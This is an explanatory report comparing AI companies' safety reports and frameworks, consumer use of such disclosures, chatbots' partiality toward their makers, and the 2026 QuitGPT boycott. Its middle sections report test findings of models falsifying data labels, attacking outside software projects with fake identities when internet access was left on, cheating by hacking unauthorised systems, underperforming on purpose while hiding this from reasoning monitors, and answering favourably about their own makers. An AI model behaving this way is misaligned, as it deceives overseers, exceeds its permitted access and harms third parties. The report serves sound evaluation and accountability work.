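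The table applies the procedure to the three companies. The OpenAI column mostly gives results from the Astra report. The Anthropic and Google columns mostly give the thresholds and commitments that readers need to interpret those companies' results.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 3 September 2026, last revised 29 September | 1 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 (published or updated) |
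| Biology | High; below the warning lines on all four current tests for Critical | CB-1 for known weapons, CB-2 for new ones | Critical Capability Level based on help to attackers |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy; the separate compliance framework covers cyberattacks | Critical Capability Level; a 2025 Gemini model set off the early warning without reaching the level |
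| AI research | Below High | Threshold at replacing all research staff or doubling the pace of progress | Framework covers machine-learning research |
| Misaligned behaviour | 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | Threshold for AI that people rely on heavily enough for sabotage to matter | Framework covers misalignment |
| Outside testing | UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four red-teaming firms | Policy promises an outside review of procedures about once a year | Involves outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
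| Release decision | Broad release, with the strongest cyber abilities limited to vetted users | General release of Fable with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity; Mythos is a separate form | Restricted access at first |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is the source for the early warning in the Google column. Google sets such alerts below its thresholds, so a model can trigger one without officially reaching the threshold. A model rated "High" by OpenAI has already crossed a threshold, so a reader who treats Google's alert as equivalent to High would overstate the risk.

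### How test conditions move a number

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for Astra on 3 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model each puzzle and carries out its moves. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The foundation considers the standard-harness score the one to use when comparing companies.

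If a rival reported 80% without describing its harness, a buyer couldn't tell whether the rival's model was better or worse than Astra at these puzzles. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as weapons tests, have the same problem, except that a low score is more convenient for the company than a high one. A company can get a low score by giving the model poor tools or too little time.

A less obvious problem is that scores depend on how a company counts refusals. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's warning line for High is 80%, based on experts' answers. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33%. It also refused some questions, or answered them only partly for safety reasons. OpenAI counts those as correct, in case the model knew the answer, which raises the score to 54 out of 60, or 90%.

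SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, leaves out refused questions instead. On OpenAI's test, that would remove 16 questions and give a score of 38 out of 44, or 86%. The same set of answers can produce a score of 63%, 86% or 90%, and only the first is below the warning line. OpenAI's method is the most cautious of the three. A company that reported only the raw score would make an equally capable model look safer.

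Safeguards can affect results even more. With Astra's standard safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that attackers could use a security flaw. With Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. An ordinary subscriber and a vetted security firm are effectively buying different products. Anthropic gives its two configurations different names, so it is easier to tell which one a result belongs to.

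The measured improvement between a company's models can depend on whether a safeguard is in place. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces for bad outcomes such as leaked data and unauthorised payments. Without instructions on when to ask the user for approval, Astra had a bad outcome in 3.4% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18.8%, about 5.5 times as many. With those instructions, the figures were 3.0% and 8.0%, about 2.7 times as many. Users get the instructions by default, so most customers should use the second comparison.

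Time and tools affected the most important result in the Astra report. To test whether Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI's experts gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents, then asked it to break into a widely used browser. After 29 hours it succeeded against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

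Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 main challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's targets also differed from OpenAI's, so the difference in tools may not explain the whole gap between their results. Someone who had only Irregular's results might reasonably have doubted that Astra was Critical. In this case OpenAI's own test produced the more alarming result, and OpenAI acted on it.

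### Why more reported problems can mean a better search

One company's report may list more problems than another's because its model is worse, or because the company ran more tests, used more sensitive monitors or let outsiders examine the model.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance (0.9983^100) of seeing no falsification, even though Astra would have been just as likely to falsify labels in each run.

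Outsiders can also find problems that a company's own tests miss. OpenAI built a test in which a model working on a very hard hacking task could cheat by attacking a system it had no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, then tested Astra in a different situation, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for them and created fake identities to gain the developers' trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs.

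All of this took place in a simulation, and that possibility often came up in Astra's reasoning, so the institute can't say how often Astra would act this way in reality. The Next Web later reported, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), that the institute had found such attacks in 29.2% of runs. The two figures may come from different settings or count different actions, so it helps to look for the tester's own publication as well as the company's summary of it.

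The seven-point summary at the top of the Astra report omits the institute's finding. It does disclose a different problem, that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at hiding its reasoning from monitors. OpenAI told both models to underperform on a test about dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read their reasoning noticed less than 11% of the cases for Astra and nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that never ran this test would have one fewer problem to report, but its customers would know less.

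To judge how hard a company looked, a reader can check a few details:

- **The number of runs.** Zero problems in 100 runs is weak evidence about behaviour that occurs once in 1,000.
- **The categories.** OpenAI now tracks 11 kinds of misaligned behaviour instead of 6, so it may find more problems in an unchanged model.
- **The testers' access.** Apollo had three days with Astra, and could read the model's reasoning for two of them.
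- **Whether the model suspected a test.** At the highest effort setting, Astra expressed such a suspicion in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo therefore considers its low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way.

### From the results to the release

Samadi suggests a useful standard in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*: a reader should be able to follow a report from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk.

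Astra's biology results meet most of this standard. Astra scored above OpenAI's warning lines on three of the four tests for High, so the company treated the model as High. It then trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and added programs that block harmful answers. In OpenAI's test of severe requests, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time even without those programs. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards on its own set of requests, and Astra refused 82.9% of those it should have. This was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.2%, but Astra failed much more often than in OpenAI's test.

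The last step is harder to follow. OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group. The group relied on an internal report, and the public has only a summary of it. OpenAI has a good reason to keep some details from attackers, but without them customers can't see how much remaining risk it decided to accept.

Business buyers should check that the safeguards in a report apply to the service they will use. OpenAI's new system for detecting misaligned behaviour covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and one of OpenAI's main developer interfaces. It doesn't cover Astra in an older interface called Chat Completions. On some requests, the system can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation.

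A comparison should also include what information is missing. For example, UK AISI didn't finish testing how well monitors can follow Astra during long tasks, and OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into. A result may also be missing because the company never ran the test, or because it published the result in another document. It's better to record a missing result as unknown than to guess it or count it as a pass.

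### Would a common format help?

The best-known international format comes from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, launched a reporting framework in which companies answer the same questions about how they follow the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all taken part. The shared questions make it easy to find, for example, each company's account of how it handles incidents. But each company describes itself as a whole and in its own words, so a buyer can't use the answers to find out how Astra did on a biology test or whether it did better than Claude.

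Stanford's company transparency reports, which follow the 100 indicators of its index, are stricter about vague answers. But two companies can both get the point for disclosing their risk thresholds even if those thresholds have nothing in common.

SB 53 sets no common tests, scoring rules or layout, so a company can comply with a summary that nobody can compare with a competitor's.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, with a three-page template that companies could fill in. They would report what each test measures, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how humans did on the same questions and how the company interpreted the result. If all three companies used the template, readers could at least see that one had counted refusals as correct and another hadn't. California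 could ask for something similar without telling companies which tests to run.

A template still wouldn't make results from different tests directly comparable. It might also encourage companies to choose easy tests just to fill in every box, so it would work best alongside outside testing.

### Comparisons that need a shared test

Readers of model reports can already compare which risks each company tested for, which outsiders took part and how long they had, and what restrictions the company put on the release. They can also reasonably compare a model with its predecessor, or with human experts, if both took the same test under the same conditions. On SecureBio's virology questions, for example, experts averaged 22.1% and Astra scored 55.8%, even before any adjustment for refusals.

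Readers can't tell from the reports whether Astra, Claude or Gemini would give a novice the most help with a weapon, whose safeguards are hardest to defeat, or which model is most likely to exceed its instructions. To answer those questions, one tester would have to give all the models the same tasks, tools and time, and apply the same rule to refusals. The tester would also have to run the tests both with the safeguards off and with the safeguards that customers get.

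Some outside testers may already have much of the data needed to compare companies' models. SecureBio reported that Astra had the highest virology score it had observed, but the Astra report doesn't name the models that scored lower. In the report's outside tests, the only models named for comparison are earlier OpenAI models. If SecureBio or UK AISI published its results for several companies in one table, buyers could compare models in a way that the companies' reports don't allow.

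## Do consumers find, understand and use this information?

Comparing two companies' model reports takes hours and some technical knowledge, and few chatbot users are likely to try. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and a quarter used them almost daily. Most of these people have no professional reason to read a safety framework. Research on how people treat privacy policies began long before safety frameworks existed, and it gives some idea of what to expect.

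### How long the reading takes

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor measured the length of the privacy policies of 75 popular websites. The median policy had 2,514 words, which takes about 10 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. They estimated that an American internet user visited about 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take about 244 hours.

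Safety frameworks are several times as long as that median policy. The table uses the same reading speed. Its word counts are rough estimates, based on seven characters per word for the frameworks and 300 words per page for the two reports. The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers several models and is still in its second chapter on page 83. The second, Anthropic's May 2025 model report for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, has 120 pages.

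| Document | Approximate words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety framework, version 3.4 | 9,000 | 36 minutes |
| OpenAI's safety framework, version 2 | 10,000 | 40 minutes |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, first 83 pages | 25,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Anthropic's model report for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 36,000 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

Someone choosing between Claude and ChatGPT would need about 76 minutes to read the two companies' safety frameworks alone. Keeping up with changes takes longer, because Anthropic put five versions of its framework into effect between February and July 2026. Reading all five in full would take three hours, although the marked-up copies make the changes quicker to find.

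Still, 76 minutes is much less than 244 hours, because people use one or two chatbots rather than 1,462 websites. Many spend longer than that choosing a phone. The bigger problem is that readers gain little. Someone who finishes both frameworks still won't know which model is safer, and cancelling one subscription will hardly change the chance of a catastrophe. Any one customer is therefore fairly sensible to skip the documents, even if everyone would be better off if more people read them.

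### Where a user would find them

When people sign up for an online service, they usually see links to its terms of use and privacy policy. They are more likely to find a safety framework on the company's website or in news about a new model. Developers can satisfy California's disclosure law by posting the framework on a website, so they don't have to link to it in the chat window or next to the subscribe button.

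Even people who look for a framework may need several clicks to reach it. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it linked "Preparedness Framework" to a 2025 post about updating the framework, so readers had to go through that post to reach the framework itself. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, a web page that introduces the company's framework, describes protocols that ensure its models "remain reliable, thoroughly tested, and aligned with human values". A casual visitor might reasonably stop at that reassurance without reading any of the thresholds.

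Unflattering information can be harder to find. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its own policy in several ways, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic said these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for admitting them. But the admission is near the bottom of a long page about versions of the policy, below a technical description of planned security controls.

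### What a quick reader misses

In the summary on page 3 of its framework, OpenAI promises safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of Critical models during development. In a table on page 6, it makes a stronger promise for cybersecurity, saying it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Someone who wanted to know whether OpenAI had to stop work on Astra would need the table and the date when OpenAI specified those safeguards and controls.

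Basic terms also vary between documents. OpenAI explains in a footnote that by "severe harm" it means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats as an example. An AI-assisted attack that killed 100 people would meet California's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

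Anthropic's Risk Report is hard to read for other reasons. One of its main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The definitions start on page 22 and the argument runs from page 39 to page 51, so a reader has to remember several technical terms while judging how small a chance "very unlikely" means. The executive summary is only about four pages, or five minutes of reading, and is a much better place for most people to start. But Anthropic chose what to put in it, and a reader can't check that choice without reading the full report.

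### What people do with privacy policies

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people read the documents they agree to. They invited 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy should have taken about half an hour to read and its terms of service about 16 minutes. Of the students, 74% used a quick sign-up option that let them skip the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it, and students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, which everyone saw.

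In one study, the terms shown to students included a clause under which users would hand over their first-born child as payment. Even so, 93% of the students accepted the terms, and 98% didn't mention the clause when the researchers asked about concerns. Some may have suspected an experiment or known that no court would enforce the clause, which would explain why they accepted it but not why they spent so little time reading. People have even less reason to open a safety framework, since a sign-up page doesn't ask them to agree to one.

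Shorter labels do better, but people still have trouble using them. Since December 2020, Apple has required apps in its store to carry a privacy label with standard categories of data, such as location and contacts. Shikun Zhang, Yuanyuan Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* and found that unfamiliar terms and a confusing structure made the labels harder to use. The users also had trouble connecting the labels with the phone's privacy settings, where they could have acted on what they read.

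Yet Apple's privacy labels may have changed consumers' behaviour. In *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (2021), Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang compared the iPhone and Android versions of the same apps, because Android had no such labels at the time. After an app's label appeared, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by an average of 14% relative to the Android version. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and other changes that affected only iPhones could explain part of the difference. But the result is hard to dismiss, because the drop was larger for apps that collected more data and for apps with close substitutes, as one would expect if consumers were using the labels.

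Companies fill in Apple's privacy labels themselves, and some get them wrong. Simon Koch, Malte Wessels and colleagues recorded the data that 1,687 apps sent after being opened and left untouched (*Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, 2022). At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that their labels didn't declare. The true share could be higher, since an app may collect much more once someone uses it. A short safety label for chatbots could have the same weakness. If a developer simply ticked a box marked "tested for dangerous abilities", more people would see the claim, but it would be no more reliable than the framework behind it.

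### What people say and what they pay for

Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to be safe. In a 2025 survey of about 3,000 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. JCOTS cites a 2026 Ipsos survey in which 60% favoured government regulation to prevent harm from AI outputs.

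These answers are about government policy. Someone can want strict rules for every company and still pick the cheapest or most capable chatbot. People who expect the government to handle safety also have less reason to research it themselves. The surveys didn't ask respondents to give anything up, either. A question such as "Would you pay $5 more a month for the company with the better safety grade?" would be more informative, though people often overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands.

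Choice experiments address part of this problem. Researchers show people several products whose price, quality and safety vary at random, and record which ones they pick. If, in a hypothetical experiment, raising a chatbot's safety grade from C to B attracted as many extra buyers as cutting its price by $3 a month, the better grade would be worth about $3 a month to the typical participant. The result is more convincing if participants spend real money and keep what they buy.

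*The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), by Janice Tsai, Serge Egelman and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether privacy ratings affect where people shop. Participants bought batteries and a sex toy online with their own payment cards, using a search engine that could show a privacy rating next to each shop. When the ratings were easy to see, participants tended to choose shops with better privacy and paid about 60 cents more for items that cost around $15.

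The 4% figure, which would be 80 cents a month on a $20 subscription, is a poor estimate for AI safety. A shop that protects a customer's data benefits that customer, whereas most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people. Chatbots also differ in quality far more than two packs of the same batteries do.

### A warning in the middle of a conversation

A more recent shopping experiment is less encouraging about labels. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent ebook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, everyone could keep the book or take a $1 bonus.

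| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

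The warning and labels reduced the share of participants choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a 12.5-point drop to a 1-point rise. The labels may have helped somewhat, but they did not come close to undoing the chatbot's influence. Conditions were about as favourable as they get for a disclosure, because it was short, it appeared beside the product when participants chose, and they had heard about it in advance.

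After the researchers explained what had happened, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen labels all along. The full explanation changed some people's decisions when the label hadn't. This suggests that the results can't be fully explained by people not minding sponsorship if the book sounds good.

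Choosing a free ebook is a low-stakes decision, and Salvi and colleagues tested labels about advertising, not safety. A bad safety grade might alarm people more than the word "Sponsored". It might also have less effect, since people would see a chatbot's grade before purchase, which may have been months ago. No participant in this experiment or Tsai's saw a safety framework or a company's safety rating. Researchers could measure a grade's effect on purchases by showing it to a random half of the visitors to a subscription page and comparing what the two halves buy.

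### Ratings written for consumers

Parents have a simpler source of advice than frameworks or expert indexes. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit known for its age ratings of films and games, also publishes risk ratings for AI products. By September 2025 it had rated Meta AI and Character.AI "unacceptable" for young people, and the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers "high risk". It rated ChatGPT "moderate", and Claude, which is meant for adults, "minimal".

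Common Sense Media's testers look for ways a product could harm its users. They pose as teenagers and check, for example, whether a chatbot discusses suicide safely, encourages disordered eating or produces sexual content. Parents can quickly understand the results and act on them. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, did something similar for privacy. In February 2024, its *Privacy Not Included* guide reviewed 11 chatbots sold as romantic partners and put a warning on every one.

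These are reasonable priorities for a consumer guide. In the Pew survey that JCOTS cites, 14% of adults had used chatbots for companionship or emotional support, and OpenAI alone faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. JCOTS found no independent, verifiable safety testing that could establish how dangerous commercial chatbots are to users. It warns that voluntary commitments by social media companies did little to reduce harm, and it recommends legislation.

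Consumer ratings measure very little of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or hack a power company. A chatbot might handle every conversation about self-harm well and still give expert help with a weapon, and a small companion app can be terrible for a lonely teenager without being able to cause a catastrophe. The labels are also easy to confuse. Common Sense Media's "high risk" refers to risk to children, while a "High" model under OpenAI's framework has dangerous abilities in biology, cybersecurity or AI research.

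Consumers would probably pay more attention to a catastrophic-risk rating if it appeared next to ratings for things they already care about. A parent who came to a ratings site for advice about self-harm could also see that one company publishes its test results and another doesn't. The site should keep the ratings separate, though, because if it averaged them into a single star rating, good parental controls could make up for a missing safety framework.

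### Asking a chatbot about its maker

Users who don't want to spend 76 minutes reading policy can ask a chatbot to summarise it, which removes most of the reading and much of the jargon. However, they are then relying on a company's product to describe that company, and several of these products have been more favourable to their own makers than to other companies.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) examines whether AI models play down their makers' controversies. The researchers collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly through the *New York Times* and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories. The 25 kinds of prompt included asking for context, whether an article was right, and what it implied about the company. Other AI models graded each answer from 1 to 5 on its language,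 content and completeness. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

A simple average would be misleading, because some models give more positive answers than others and some scandals are worse. Finke and Casper therefore adjusted for the model, the story, the prompt and the grader, and tested whether a model's answers were more favourable when they were about its own maker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude's answers average 3.2 on stories about Anthropic and 3.0 on stories about rivals, while other companies' models average 3.1 and 3.0 on the same stories. Claude's gap is 0.2 and the others' is 0.1, so Claude's answers favour Anthropic by an extra 0.1 points.

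The study reports this partiality on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model is always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. The last column converts the result to points on the graders' five-point scale.

| Company | Partiality (95% confidence interval) | Points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 (0.135 to 0.161) | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 (0.065 to 0.099) | 0.33 |
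| Anthropic | 0.047 (0.031 to 0.064) | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 (0.023 to 0.048) | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 (−0.015 to 0.022) | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.012) | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 (−0.025 to 0.002) | −0.04 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three. Anthropic's and OpenAI's intervals overlap, so the study doesn't establish which of the two is more partial. Their effects, 0.14 and 0.19 points, are small enough that a user would be unlikely to notice them in any one answer, but if they show up across millions of conversations, they could make people react less strongly to bad news about a company.

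Some individual answers were much more lopsided. Claude Opus 4.7 was given a customer's blog post about waiting more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. Asked for a single recommendation, it advised keeping the subscription. GPT-5.5, given a post about errors by an OpenAI model, advised against a boycott. Finke and Casper picked these examples because they were unusually favourable, and both answers might be good advice. But such advice matters to someone deciding whether to switch.

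The study doesn't establish why this happens. A company might deliberately train a model to protect its reputation, or the model might develop the tendency without anyone intending it, for instance through training on employees' writing. Finke and Casper point out that Anthropic tells Claude to be even-handed on political topics but also to be cautious about causing the company reputational harm, and the two instructions can conflict. They suggest models should disclose the conflict of interest, which Claude did in a small fraction of answers.

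There are reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The models may have detected that they were being tested, and the researchers had few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. For all four companies whose models were partial, the newest model was the least partial. The problem may be fading, or newer models may be better at detecting tests.

Finke and Casper also studied news stories, and a model might treat its maker's safety framework differently. Giving a chatbot the document may not be enough, though, because the models in the study had been given the articles they discussed. It is safer to give the framework to another company's chatbot, ask for the exact sentences behind each claim, and check them against the document. For OpenAI's framework, a good first question is what the company must do when a model reaches the Critical threshold. The table on page 6 includes a promise to halt development,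 so an answer that leaves this out is incomplete.

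## What happened when users left ChatGPT in protest?

Hardly any customers read safety frameworks, but in late February 2026 many people deleted ChatGPT and downloaded a competitor's chatbot because of how the two companies had behaved. Analytics firms tracked both apps daily, and OpenAI changed a government contract within three days. This makes the episode the best evidence so far on whether users can influence an AI company.

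### From a political donation to the Pentagon

The QuitGPT campaign started on Reddit and Instagram in early February. Campaigners first objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. According to TechRadar's *QuitGPT*, half of the money came from his wife. Campaigners also objected to a GPT-4 tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used to screen job applicants. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) also reports the complaint that ChatGPT had become long-winded and preachy. None of these grievances concerned catastrophic risk. The organisers suggested Claude, Google's Gemini or Perplexity, an AI search service, as replacements.

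Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon then gave the campaign a much larger cause. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had been the only one of its peers approved to work on classified military systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the Pentagon then told Anthropic to allow unrestricted use or be labeled a "supply chain risk", which would end its federal contracts and stop companies that work with the government from working with it.

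On Friday 27 February Anthropic held its position, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. On Saturday Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store, Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. The Pentagon had formally applied the label by 6 March and Anthropic sued on 9 March, according to news reports cited in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) and *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026).

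The two companies described similar limits on military use. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, that it shared both of Anthropic's red lines and had a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. They differed over how to guarantee those limits. Anthropic wanted them written explicitly into law or contract terms and lost its contract when it didn't get them. OpenAI accepted a contract for "all lawful purposes" and relied on existing law, its own filters, cloud-only access and security-cleared staff to keep the Pentagon within the limits. It argued that this was easier to enforce than Anthropic's earlier military contract. This gave customers a real difference to respond to, but a smaller one than if one company had refused surveillance and the other had agreed to it.

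### What the uninstall figures measure

The most quoted number from that weekend is a 295% surge in uninstalls. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, explains that the analytics firm Sensor Tower compared Saturday 28 February with the day before, for the US app only. At that rate, a hypothetical 1,000 uninstalls on Friday would have become 3,950 on Saturday. Sensor Tower didn't publish the actual counts, so the 295% can't be converted into a share of ChatGPT's users. Over the first four days, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days.

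Use of the app changed much less than uninstalls did. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but Sensor Tower put them only 2% below their 23 February level. Website visits on Sunday were 17% below those on 23 February, but that was a Monday, and many people use ChatGPT for work. Worldwide, daily users of the app rose 3% on the Monday after the deal. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, so uninstalls don't measure how much money OpenAI lost.

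Claude's downloads did grow, but from a low base. US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and in-app subscription revenue rose by about a quarter on each day. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large. Claude had also already been climbing the App Store rankings for weeks, from 124th on 28 January to apparently somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, although climbing the last twenty places takes far more downloads than climbing the first hundred.

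Analytics firms disagree about whether ChatGPT's downloads rose or fell on 1 March. Sensor Tower estimated that they fell 5%. Digiday cites a Similarweb estimate that they rose 3.67% to 312,210, compared with 185,510 for Claude. By Sensor Tower's count, Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads on 2 March.

The organisers' figure grew from 17,000 signed pledges in mid-February to 2.5 million in early March. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that the larger number includes people who cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all 2.5 million had left, that would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The share of paying subscribers could have been much higher, but the organisers didn't say how many of the 2.5 million were subscribers. *Raving Against the Machine*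 later reported that the campaign had mobilised over four million people to cancel subscriptions. If the organisers were still counting the same way, many of those people had only made a pledge or shared a post.

### What OpenAI changed, and why

On Monday 2 March, OpenAI published new wording for its contract with the Pentagon. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". This left a gap because the government can buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers. The new text bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and explicitly covers purchased data. OpenAI added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

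The amendment covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so a lot depends on how the Pentagon describes its purpose. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled messages that week raised further questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. The amendment did not change the wording on autonomous weapons, Anthropic's other red line. That wording bars OpenAI's models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that nobody had formally signed the new language when OpenAI announced it.

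According to Axios, the change followed a "widespread backlash" over surveillance, and Sam Altman himself approached the Pentagon to rework the contract. Customers were part of that backlash, and OpenAI could presumably see their cancellations, but it couldn't tell from a cancellation alone which clause to fix.

OpenAI's staff could be more specific than the users who left. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said it had become clear over the weekend that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered" (TechRadar). Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter during the dispute (Townhall, 2026). Altman first admitted in a message to employees that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and he had planned an all-staff meeting for the next day. Lawmakers probably mattered less, since they rarely act within three days.

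The most likely explanation is that public anger made OpenAI want a quick change, while critics and staff determined what the change would be. The uninstalls, bad press and staff objections all came on the same weekend, so outsiders can't separate their effects.

Lost subscriptions could have mattered financially. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million for one year. About 833,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in the same amount in a year. If all 700,000 pledges that QuitGPT claimed in February had become cancellations, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, but neither OpenAI nor the organisers have shown that cancellations came close to that number.

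Research on older boycotts suggests that press attention matters more than lost sales. Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott got a lot of media coverage and when their reputation or sales had already declined. King has since argued that coverage predicts success better than the number of consumers who take part. His evidence is observational, and editors may give more space to boycotts that already seem to be working.

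OpenAI resembled the companies King described as vulnerable. Its share of the US chatbot market was falling before the boycott, and Altman had publicly admitted that it "screwed up" the quality of ChatGPT's writing. It also had to consider investors. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) found that the campaign was still active in June, as OpenAI considered selling shares to the public.

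In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged the makers or users of AI systems through protests, complaints and lawsuits. Success was often partial or reversible. They chose well-documented cases, so their results can't be used to estimate a general success rate. They advise keeping up the pressure until a promised change takes effect, which is relevant here because OpenAI announced a contract amendment before anyone had signed it.

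The Pentagon also gave up little by agreeing in the amendment not to spy on Americans, since it insisted it had never intended to. Customers who wanted OpenAI to delay a profitable model would be asking it to give up far more.

### Did the switch last?

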